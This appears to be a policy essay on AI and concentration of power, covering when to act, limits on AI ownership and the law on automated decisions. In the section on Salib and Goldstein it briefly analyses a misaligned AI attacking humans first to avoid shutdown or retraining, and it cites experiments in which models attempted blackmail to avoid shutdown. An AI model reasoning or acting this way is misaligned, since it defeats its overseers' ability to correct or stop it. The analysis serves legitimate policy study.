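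One of the feedback loops Meadows describes is the compounding of wealth. She thought weakening such a loop was more effective than compensating the people it leaves behind, and she cited progressive income taxes and inheritance taxes as ways to weaken it. So a tax's leverage depends on whether it changes how fast the owners' lead grows. Her ranking is a useful prompt, but she called it tentative, and it rests on her experience building models rather than on measurements.

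Meadows also warned that the more powerful a change is, the harder people will resist it. This is one reason to score leverage and time-sensitivity separately, since a very effective policy can become impossible to pass.

Another reason is that the two scores measure different things. Suppose a tax would prevent 50% of the expected harm, and delay would reduce its effect by a tenth. A law requiring firms to record how many people they employ in each task would prevent only 5%, but delay would eliminate its effect entirely, because nobody can collect those records afterwards. The two are equally urgent, since delaying either would reduce the harm prevented by five percentage points. But never passing the tax would lose ten times as much as never passing the record-keeping law. A legislature can therefore use urgency to decide what to do this year, and leverage to decide which measures the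 finished programme can't do without.

### Why control gets harder as evidence improves

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty, known as the dilemma of control or the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, control is expensive and slow.

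Collingridge also looked for ways around the dilemma, as Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistake. Where they couldn't know that cost in advance, they should choose options with low fixed costs, keep several technologies available and avoid depending on a few very large installations. His examples of inflexible technology included nuclear power and the US space shuttle, which needed large amounts of capital, long lead times and specialised infrastructure. The biggest AI data centres have much in common with them. Smaller and more varied systems are more flexible but give up economies of scale. Genus and Stirling fault Collingridge for not explaining how the people affected by a technology would get any influence over it.

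W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how an early lead can become self-reinforcing. In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose a buyer values technology B at 10 more than technology A, and each existing user adds 1 to a technology's value. This buyer will still choose A once it has over 10 more users than B. From then on everybody chooses A, even if B would have served them better in the long run. A small subsidy for B at the start could have changed the outcome, while a later one would have to outweigh A's accumulated advantage. If the benefit of extra users levels off, however, both technologies can survive.

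In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that such increasing returns are especially strong in politics. Groups that hold authority can rewrite the rules to give themselves more of it, and people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change. Competition also puts less pressure on a bad law than on a bad product. This account fits well with the Russian and eastern European managers who stalled reform once they had profited from it.

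In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some problems can safely wait until very capable AI is available to help. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, searching for drugs by hand today achieves little, because later work will far exceed it. They think concentration of power cannot wait, because people could use moderately capable AI to entrench themselves first, and would then control the more capable AI that might have helped restore the balance.

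The chance to intervene may pass before the problem is fully visible, partly because early rules set precedents. The last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted almost sixty years with little change. Institutions also take years to build. Curl and Rozenshtein note that Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024, then postponed its provisions until at least June 2026.

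The other reason is that people will agree to share power only while they don't know who will have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The expected share is the same, but most people value the first fifth much more than the last. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share unless it is already bound to. Norway's claim to its offshore oil also came early, before anyone knew who would profit from it.

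This makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because evidence that power is becoming concentrated will usually also show who is gaining it. The case for correction would become clear just as the winners had the most reason to fight it. However, the bargain works only if today's leaders trust the agreement to hold and are unsure of winning, since a company that already expects to dominate has little reason to sign.

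### The case for waiting

The economic theory of waiting began with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to build on a piece of land or preserve it when nobody knows how valuable the undeveloped land will be. An owner who waits can still build later, but can't undo the building if the undeveloped land turns out to have been more valuable. Being able to act on later information therefore has a value of its own, called option value (or quasi-option value, to distinguish it from a related idea). People who ignore this value take irreversible steps too soon.

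In AI policy, acting and waiting may both be irreversible. A law that creates a powerful new agency may be hard to repeal, and a fortune that has bought political influence may be hard to tax. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied pollution that becomes irreversible if nobody controls it in time. They call a period critical if, without action in that period, acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever people learned in between. In a critical period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, leaving a later chance to act, the prospect of learning could favour either acting now or waiting.

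Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, provides the best formal case for waiting. A pollution rule has costs that society can't recover, such as equipment that factories must scrap. Paying them now gives up the chance to discover that the harm was small. In Pindyck's basic model, the harm from each unit of pollution drifts randomly over time, and a government should act only when it exceeds the ordinary cost-benefit threshold by a certain factor. With a 4% discount rate and no upward trend in harm, the formula gives these factors:

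| Yearly volatility of the harm | Harm needed, as a multiple of the ordinary threshold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 3.7 |

More uncertainty therefore justifies more delay, which is a serious challenge to anyone who treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to act immediately. But the model assumes that a government can adopt the same policy in any later year at the same cost, which people worried about concentrated power deny. It also assumes that the government recovers none of that cost if the policy proves unnecessary, which Pindyck concedes may be extreme.

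Waiting also has practical advantages. Competition may bring prices down and spread the technology, as happened with personal computers. A richer society could afford more generous policies, and better AI could help officials design them. Early rules may also address the wrong problems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He says this is why his company favoured disclosure rules over stricter ones when it first considered AI legislation. He now wants binding safety tests because he thinks those dangers have become clear.

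Amodei warns that society could get stuck with very fast growth and extreme inequality, but he is still fairly patient about economic policy. For now, he proposes better measurement and incentives for employers to keep workers, with long-term income support if job losses prove large and lasting. Waiting is sensible for payments that a government can start whenever people need them, but riskier for anything that requires the owners' consent. Amodei leads a company whose owners would be among those asked to consent.

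### A rule for acting now or waiting

A simple calculation can combine these arguments. It needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that harmful concentration will occur without the policy.
- L is the loss it would cause.
- e is the share of that loss the policy would prevent, written e_now if a government acts now and e_later if it acts later.
- q is the chance that the window is still open once the evidence is clear.
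- c is the cost of the policy, again written c_now or c_later.

A government that acts now pays the cost whether or not the danger is real. On average it gains

pL × e_now − c_now

A government that waits pays only if the danger turns out to be real and the window is still open. On average it gains

pq × (L × e_later − c_later)

Acting now is better when its average gain is larger. Rearranging the terms gives the rule:

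**Act now if pL(e_now − q × e_later) > c_now − pq × c_later**

The left side is the extra harm that early action prevents, and the right side is its extra cost. Suppose p is 0.3, L is 100, and the policy prevents half the loss at a cost of 5 whenever the government adopts it.

| | q = 0.4 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra harm prevented by acting now | 9 | 1.5 |
| Extra cost of acting now | 4.4 | 3.65 |
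| Better choice | Act now | Wait |

Acting now gains 10 on average, whether the window is likely to close or stay open. Waiting gains an average of 5.4 if the window will probably close and 12.15 if it will probably stay open. The two choices are equal when q, the probability that the window stays open, is about 0.74. If the window were certain to stay open, waiting would be better by 3.5, because it has a 70% chance of avoiding a wasted cost of 5.

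These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The rule also assumes that a government that waits will learn for certain whether the danger is real.

All six criteria affect the calculation. Leverage, evasion and foreign cooperation determine e. Time-sensitivity is the share of the policy's effect that would be lost by waiting, which is 60% in the first case and 10% in the second. The cost if the fear proves wrong is the part of c that early action wastes. If the policy moves power to another holder, that either lowers e or creates a new loss.

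### Where the rule can mislead

Nobody knows p, and forecasters disagree widely about AI, but people don't always have to settle that disagreement before deciding whether to act. With the same numbers and q at 0.4, acting now is better for anyone who puts p above about 16%. With q at 0.9, that threshold rises to about 53%. Two people who put p at 20% and 60% should therefore both act now in the first case, but would disagree in the second. Arguing about how long the window will last may be more useful, since constitutions, election dates and the time needed to pass a law provide some evidence on that.

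L is harder to estimate, because it includes lost political freedom as well as lost income. Anyone can justify almost any policy by assuming a large enough L. But a badly designed policy could cause a loss of the same size, for example by giving a government permanent control of AI. If early action had even a 5% chance of causing the full loss of 100, and later action had no such chance, the expected cost of acting now would rise from 5 to 10. Waiting would then be slightly better even with q at 0.4.

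Early laws may also work less well because the people writing them know less. If q is 0.4, an early law has to prevent about 35% of the loss to be worth passing now, compared with 50% for the later one, so it can be noticeably less effective and still be the better choice. This no longer holds if the early law prevents the later one from ever passing, as a half-finished reform of the kind Hellman described might.

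Imperfect evidence weakens the case for waiting. Suppose officials who wait recognise a real danger only 80% of the time and see a false one 10% of the time. Even with q at 0.9, the average gain from waiting falls from 12.15 to about 9.4, below the 10 from acting now. Mistakes this large seem quite possible when AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and can keep it private.

A government can also take a partial step rather than act fully or wait. Fisher and Hanemann note that either acting or waiting may produce information, which the rule ignores. A small trial could show how a policy works before a country commits to it, while leaving firms alone could show whether competition spreads the gains. Other measures are valuable mainly because they keep later choices available. Amodei puts disclosure laws, limits on chip exports and data on job losses in this group. They may do little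 to reduce concentration directly, but they could improve the evidence or give governments more time to use it.

The rule also judges policies one at a time, though some work only together. Prewitt argues that freely available AI models, state action and collective bargaining over data would each be insufficient alone. For example, people who pool valuable data gain more bargaining power if they can use it to build a competitive model themselves, which requires good models to be freely available. Prewitt supports this with thought experiments rather than a tested case, but it is plausible that the policies depend on each other.

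Suppose two policies cost 5 each and achieve nothing separately, but together prevent 60% of the loss. A government that evaluated each policy alone would reject both, but with p and L as before, adopting both now gains 8 on average. If each has an independent 70% chance of still being possible later, the chance that both will be is only 49%. Waiting then gains about 7.4 on average, so acting now is better. An official who mistakenly used 70% for the pair would expect waiting to gain 10.5, and would wait.

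## Limits on what AI systems may own

Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with most property if the law ever lets them own it. Forbidding AI ownership would take nothing away from anyone today. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) found that no court or government had recognised an AI system as a legal person, with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. But a useful limit is hard to write, because an AI system can control an asset without owning it.

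### Control without legal title

Legal title to an asset is the claim that courts enforce, shown by the name on a deed, bank account or share register. Practical control is the ability to decide what happens to the asset. Different parties often hold the two, as when a fund manager decides where to invest money that belongs to pensioners.

AI systems can gain practical control in much the same way. In the simplest case, a person gives an AI agent access to a bank or brokerage account and permission to spend. The person remains the legal owner and can withdraw the permission, but may never look at the individual payments. A digital wallet can give the AI more control. Whoever has the wallet's private key, a secret code, can move the money, and the payment network doesn't check whether the keyholder is human. If only the software has the key, a court can't recover the money by sending an order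 to a bank.

An AI system could control property without owning it if a trustee or company holds the title. A trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit, and a trust's founding document could require a human trustee to follow an AI system's instructions. Someone could also own all of a company's shares, leave every decision to AI and take no further interest. Outsiders would struggle to notice. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware and Wyoming let people form a limited liability company without naming its owners in the public filing. The US Treasury has also exempted US-created companies from reporting their owners to it.

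In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a company run by an algorithm might need no human owner. In his proposal, a founder forms a limited liability company as its only member, or owner, signs an agreement that binds it to act on an algorithm's decisions, transfers assets to it and then resigns. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default that the agreement could override. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this reading. Even if no court did, two such companies could perhaps own each other. The algorithm would not legally own anything, but it would run a company whose property no person could claim.

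### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of personhood | Stop courts and agencies from treating an AI system as a legal person | Accounts, trusts and companies that AI runs |
| Ban on title | Stop anyone from registering property in an AI system's name | The same arrangements, with a person's or company's name on the title |
| Cap on unsupervised spending | Require a person to approve spending above a set amount | Approval by people who don't read what they approve |
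| A named person or firm answerable for every asset | Give courts and tax authorities someone to pursue | Nominal owners with no money, and very rich real ones |

The first two limits concern title and the last two concern control. A legislature can choose among them because it can grant some parts of legal personhood without granting others. Liebman describes a "bundle theory", on which personhood is a cluster of separate capacities, such as owning property or bearing liability. A state could let an AI-run entity pay damages without letting it buy land, or make contracts without letting it vote.

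A spending cap would have to apply to an AI agent's total spending, because under a limit of $10,000 per payment, the agent could still make a thousand payments of $9,999 and spend almost $10 million. The cap would also require data that governments don't yet collect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the scale of unsupervised AI spending as one sign of how much economic influence people have lost.

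### State laws and bills

US states have mostly chosen to deny AI personhood. Idaho acted first, in 2022, though the bill's sponsor was mainly concerned about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and farm animals. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The first draft omitted "nonhuman", so it would have covered people too. The final text preserves the legal status of companies and other entities that Idaho already recognised. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, cited by Liebman, thinks Idaho should repeal the ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates.

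Utah followed in 2024 with a law that bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI and many other things, including weather. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

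AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four enacted bans, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota's 2023 law is a weak example because, as Liebman explains, legislators removed the prohibition before passing it and left only a general definition of "person" for interpreting statutes.

Tennessee's law, which became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, also works through a definition. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, says it clarifies that "person" in the state code excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine". The state House passed it 93 to 2. Yet Tennessee also lets decentralised autonomous organisations, which software can govern, register as legal entities under a different part of the code from the new definition.

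The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is much more detailed. It would bar AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to" any property, including land, bank accounts and digital assets. Everything an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Companies could not appoint AI systems as directors or managers, and owners would have to supervise any system that could foreseeably affect people or property. Courts could hold a parent company liable if it had underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

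Ohio's bill is still in the House technology committee, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and it will lapse when the legislative session ends at the close of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the bill stopped in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. Missouri's proposed AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act resembles the Ohio bill, and a Kentucky legislator announced a similar one in September, as James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

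Delaware, by contrast, is considering a law that would create a kind of company, called an AIC, for an AI agent to run. State law currently requires a corporation's directors to be human. During a supervised pilot, an AIC could sign contracts, own property and be sued, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026). The law was still a proposal in mid-November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described transparency as a major open question.

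### Why limit AI ownership

Most sponsors want to stop people from using AI to escape blame. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to find that a human transgressed, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". The Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) gives a similar reason for that state's bill. The aim is sensible, but existing law already holds people and companies responsible for most harm their products cause, so for now the bans mainly prevent judges from changing that.

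Another reason to limit AI ownership is that it could concentrate wealth. People spend their wealth, give it away and divide it among their heirs, while an AI-run company could reinvest everything indefinitely. That advantage alone would shift wealth slowly. If human owners spend three percentage points of their return each year and AI-run companies spend nothing, the companies' share of all wealth would take about 150 years to rise from 1% to 50%. AI ownership becomes a pressing problem only if AI systems also earn much higher returns than people do, as Mowshowitz expects.

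AI-held wealth would also be unusually hard to win back. Unlike a human billionaire, an AI system may have no family, friends or reputation and may never die, and its operators can copy it. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* opposes broad bans but accepts that a powerful AI system could use property and contracts to accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense. It suggests narrower measures, such as barring AI from bank accounts or the stock market.

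*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting leading AI systems personhood, with rights of their own, would be disastrous. It also examines the dangers of "machine corporations", which would give AI the legal standing of a company. The paper recommends control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that people can read.

### Why such limits may not last

Kulveit and colleagues propose restrictions on what AI systems may own, but expect limits on AI influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". A limit gives up some of the value that AI could have produced. If AI chooses suppliers better and faster than people do, a company that waits for human approval earns less. The more value a limit gives up, the more companies gain by evading it, perhaps by keeping a manager who approves whatever the AI system proposes. Countries face the same pressure, and if only some impose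 limits, the strongest economies could end up in the places where people have lost the most influence.

These reasons apply more to some of the four limits than to others. Registering an owner costs a business very little, so only those who want to hide have much to gain from evading the rule. Requiring a person to approve every large payment could cost a great deal once AI agents trade with one another in seconds. The registration rule should therefore last longer, even though the approval rule does more to preserve human control. International competition is also less of a threat to rules on title, because a country can refuse to recognise an AI system's claim to land or shares within its borders, whatever other countries allow.

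A registration rule that held for only five years could still be useful in a fast AI transition, because it could cover the time a legislature needs to decide who should own AI firms. Kulveit and colleagues likewise see such limits as possible steps towards more robust solutions.

### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. They consider systems whose goals conflict with human goals. People can shut down or retrain such a system at any time, so it has a reason to attack first, and people who realise this have a reason to act before it does. They treat this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked.

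The game's hypothetical payoffs are below. The first number in each pair is the result for people, and the second is the result for the AI system.

| | AI system stays peaceful | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system holds back, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

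Property and contract rights could change the result by allowing trade. An AI system that can keep what it earns, and sue a customer who cheats it, can sell its work and spend the proceeds on its own goals. Suppose this trade is worth 4 to each side but ends if either attacks. Peace now gives each side 7, compared with 5 for attacking a peaceful opponent, so neither has a reason to attack first if each expects the other to stay peaceful. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so these rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

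In *AI Rights for Economic Flourishing* (2025), Goldstein and Salib extend the argument to economic growth. An AI system with its own goals has little reason to work well for an owner who takes everything it produces. If it could keep some of its earnings, it would have a reason to look for the most valuable work and do it honestly. They draw on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

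The peace argument holds only while trade is worth more to the AI system than an attack. If the system became strong enough to gain 8 by attacking, trade worth 4 would no longer restrain it. Comparative advantage doesn't solve this, since it implies that some trade is beneficial but not that people would earn enough from it to live on, or that the AI system would gain more by trading than by seizing what it wants. The rights would also help an AI system build the wealth that could make an attack succeed. The case for them is therefore stronger while people and AI systems still need each other than after full automation.

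Both arguments also assume that AI systems have goals their owners didn't choose. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, they need neither wages nor a peace treaty, and giving them property would achieve little. But developers can't yet rule out that AI systems will pursue other goals. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

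### Registered companies for AI agents

*How to Count AIs* offers a more cautious version of the same idea. It begins with a practical problem: AI agents copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear, so the victim of a harmful act may be unable to find out which agent did it or for whom. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI would run but human beings would own:

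1. A person forms the A-corp and registers publicly as its owner. A later sale takes effect only once the registry records it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a private key. The law treats an action as the company's own only if it carries a digital certificate made with that key.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other agents. One may only compare prices, for example, while another may spend up to $100.
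4. Banks and suppliers check the certificate against a public registry, which can also list limits such as a maximum payment of $10,000.
5. If an agent causes harm, the victim sues the A-corp. The owner can lose the money invested in it, and courts can pursue the owner's other assets in cases such as fraud or deliberate underfunding.

Arbel and colleagues think this structure would influence AI systems directly, because almost any goal requires money and compute, and a court could take both from an A-corp that broke the law. The AI manager would therefore give broad permissions only to agents it trusted. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money and close. The argument is based on how ordinary companies work, and nobody has yet tested whether AI agents would respond the same way.

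They doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot check its credentials beforehand, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps when doing significant business with the public, and require businesses to check that they do.

A compulsory A-corp would restrict AI ownership as well as permit it. It would require a named human owner and spending limits that outsiders can verify, which is more than any enacted ban provides. Hoel and Aguirre also want registration, so the main disagreement is whether a human must control the company or need only own it. Ownership still gives a person considerable power. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could withdraw all the money as dividends and close the A-corp, although they think some owners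 would let successful AI managers spend some of it on the AIs' own goals.

Limited liability is the weakest part of the proposal. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create (abstract in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). If an owner puts $1 million into one A-corp and it causes $1 million of damage, the victim can recover all of it. If the owner divides the money equally among 100 A-corps, the victim can recover only $10,000 from the one responsible. Zucca adds that many entities may run on the same AI model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once, while the model's developer pays only a small part of the cost.

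Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs and practical inconvenience to discourage splitting, but AI could handle most of the inconvenience. Making owners answerable for all their A-corps together would be a better remedy. Arbel and colleagues are open to this kind of change and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

### Concentration among human owners

None of these rules determines how many people share the wealth. Suppose AI-run businesses earn 50 units of a national income of 100, and a ban on AI ownership ensures that all 50 go to human shareholders. If Americans owned these businesses in the same proportions as they own public stock, the richest 1% of households would receive 27 units and the poorer half of the population would share half a unit, based on Trammell and Patel's estimates.

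A ban could even make ownership more concentrated. The Ohio bill would assign an AI system's assets to whoever is responsible for its development, deployment or operation. That could be the developer, the business that uses the system or an individual customer, and the bill has no rule for choosing between them. Courts would probably favour the user in most cases, but a large developer could cite the wording to claim assets in a dispute with a small customer.

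Arbel and colleagues use the same weakness to defend A-corps. They argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and voters could let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of trustworthy conduct. But this also depends on elected governments keeping enough power to impose such rules, and the humans who own A-corps could lobby against the rules like any other owners.

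Requiring assets to have human owners still has some value. A public wealth fund can buy shares only if someone can sell them, and a court can enforce a judgment only against an owner it can find. If AI systems controlled companies with no human owners, a government would have to take control of the assets before it could redistribute them. A rule on ownership therefore works best as support for policies that spread wealth among people.

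### Verdict on the criteria

| Criterion | Bans on AI personhood or title | A registered, answerable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Low, because AI can control assets without owning them | Low alone, moderate when combined with taxes or public ownership |
| Time-sensitivity | Low to moderate | Moderate, rising quickly if states approve AI-run companies |
| Resistance to evasion | Low | Moderate if banks and cloud providers must check, low otherwise |
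| Need for international agreement | Low for local property | Moderate, since agents and wallets operate across borders |
| Cost if the fear proves wrong | Low now, higher if a permanent ban blocks useful legal forms | Low |
| Risk of moving power to another holder | Moderate, because assets go to existing AI owners | Low to moderate, because a registry also helps governments monitor business |

Both kinds of rule are easier to pass before AI-run companies hold much wealth. The votes in Tennessee and Oklahoma were lopsided partly because nobody stood to lose money. Once such companies exist, their owners, lenders and lawyers will have reasons to defend them, and so will any state that earns fees from registering them. Delaware already depends heavily on revenue from registering companies. Its trial would be a good time to require public ownership records and joint liability, since the state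 could make them conditions for forming the first AI-run companies.

Voting early is less valuable if the law addresses the wrong question, and the enacted bans cover a form of ownership that hardly anyone uses but do not cover AI-run companies. The Regulatory Review found that no state had included an expiry date and suggested a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to vote again. That would suit a ban on personhood, since later evidence about AI systems could change whether the ban is justified. There is less reason to let a requirement to name the owner expire, because it would be useful under almost any forecast.

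## Legal authority for decisions made by AI

The power to decide is separate from ownership. A bank's lending staff don't own the money they lend, but they decide who gets a mortgage. If the bank replaces them with an AI system, that power passes to whoever chooses the system's goals, its data and the minimum score for approval. The same applies to hiring, welfare benefits, building permits and investment. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to let AI make many of these decisions.

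AI could concentrate this power because one system can make so many decisions. A loan officer who is too strict harms a few hundred applicants, while a bank with a million applicants can refuse 20,000 more people by raising its cut-off score enough to fail another 2%. Shared systems also remove an applicant's chance of a different decision elsewhere. If five lenders each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing a sound borrower, the chance that all five refuse is about 0.03%, but it rises to 20% if they all rely on the same score.

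*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems have become centres of power in their own right, and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It correctly points out that legal doctrines on fair procedure and the delegation of public power assume a human decision-maker. But calling an AI system an actor could obscure who chose its settings. In the main court cases so far, an identifiable company or agency chose them.

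### Two default rules

A legal system can let AI make any decision that no law forbids, or it can forbid automated decisions unless a statute allows them. An automated decision here means one that a computer system makes without meaningful human judgement and that has legal or similarly serious effects. American businesses mostly work under the first rule. A lender, for example, may let software refuse loans as long as the results don't break another law, such as the ban on racial discrimination.

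The legal default determines who benefits when a legislature is slow to act. If AI may make any decision that no law forbids, its authority grows as organizations buy more software, and opponents must win a legislative majority against firms that already profit from it. If automation requires a statute, people keep the authority until supporters of automation persuade the legislature. Requiring a statute is a considerable advantage in a fast AI transition, because those who gain from a partial reform are good at blocking the rest of it.

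The restrictive default also has drawbacks. Legislators don't have time to approve thousands of harmless uses one by one, so they are likely to pass broad permissions that restrict very little. Companies with good lobbyists would get their permissions first. The restrictive default makes most sense for decisions that people can't easily avoid or undo, such as a refusal of benefits.

### Germany and the European Union

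Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, is the clearest restrictive rule. A public authority may leave a decision entirely to a machine only if a legal provision allows it and the law leaves the authority no discretion or room for judgement. A machine could therefore calculate a fixed fee, but not decide whether a café's outdoor tables would disturb the neighbours too much. Tax law has its own version, which lets taxpayers have an official look at their return by writing an explanation in a free-text box.

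Section 35a has two large gaps. It covers only full automation, so an authority can avoid it by having an official click "approve". The legal provision it requires can also be a ministry's regulation, so parliament need not vote on each use.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extends a similar rule to private companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

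In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided who is responsible when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sells lenders estimates of how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also read Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers such decisions, as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

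The ruling places responsibility on whoever sets up the system. Without it, the lender could have said that it didn't know the reasons, and SCHUFA could have said that it hadn't made the decision. But the Court didn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, so companies can argue that their staff also considered other things. In a 2025 case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used.

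The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may fully automate a decision. It would also let them treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. Under the existing text, the fact that a human could decide is a good argument that automation isn't necessary, so the change would remove one of the main limits on private automation. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the new text before it can take effect.

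### Britain and Australia

Britain has already moved towards the permissive default. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may fully automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the result and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define that phrase by regulation, without a new Act. It is now mostly up to individuals to notice that something went wrong and find the time to complain.

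Australian courts have struggled with whether a machine's output is a decision. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter, generated from a template, stating that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000. He paid, but the office then demanded more interest and said the letter had been a mistake. In 2018 the Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office, holding that there had been no decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, thought the legal idea of a decision had to change to reflect how agencies now work.

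*Pintarich* protected the agency that used a machine, though the ruling looks like a strict limit on machines. If a computer-generated letter isn't a decision, the agency need not honour it, and the person who received it may have nothing to challenge in court. Many Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's own decision. Social security law contains such a clause, which gives people something to appeal against but hardly restricts what the agency may automate.

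Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a very simple automated system can do. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used annual tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would flag her as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and she would have to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

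Staff had previously checked such mismatches themselves. Automation increased the department's caseload from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had forecast savings of about A$4.8 billion, but the royal commission that investigated the scheme calculated that it had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

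Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way would need a change in the law. Tribunal members later cancelled individual debts for the same reason. The government didn't appeal against those rulings, so they stayed unpublished and the system kept sending letters. A right to human review can therefore correct one person's case without changing the rule that caused the error. The royal commission's 2023 report recommended a new legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

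### Company boards

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires corporate directors to be human, which gives shareholders someone to sue if the board neglects its duties. But directors can delegate nearly all daily management and may rely in good faith on expert advice. A board that approved every plan an AI system proposed would probably still satisfy the requirement for human directors. Delaware does not require human managers for limited liability companies, so a founder who wants AI to manage a business can choose that form.

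### Whether human oversight works

Most of these laws assume that a person who checks a machine's work will catch its mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Worse, human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift blame from the officials who bought it to the employee who operates it.

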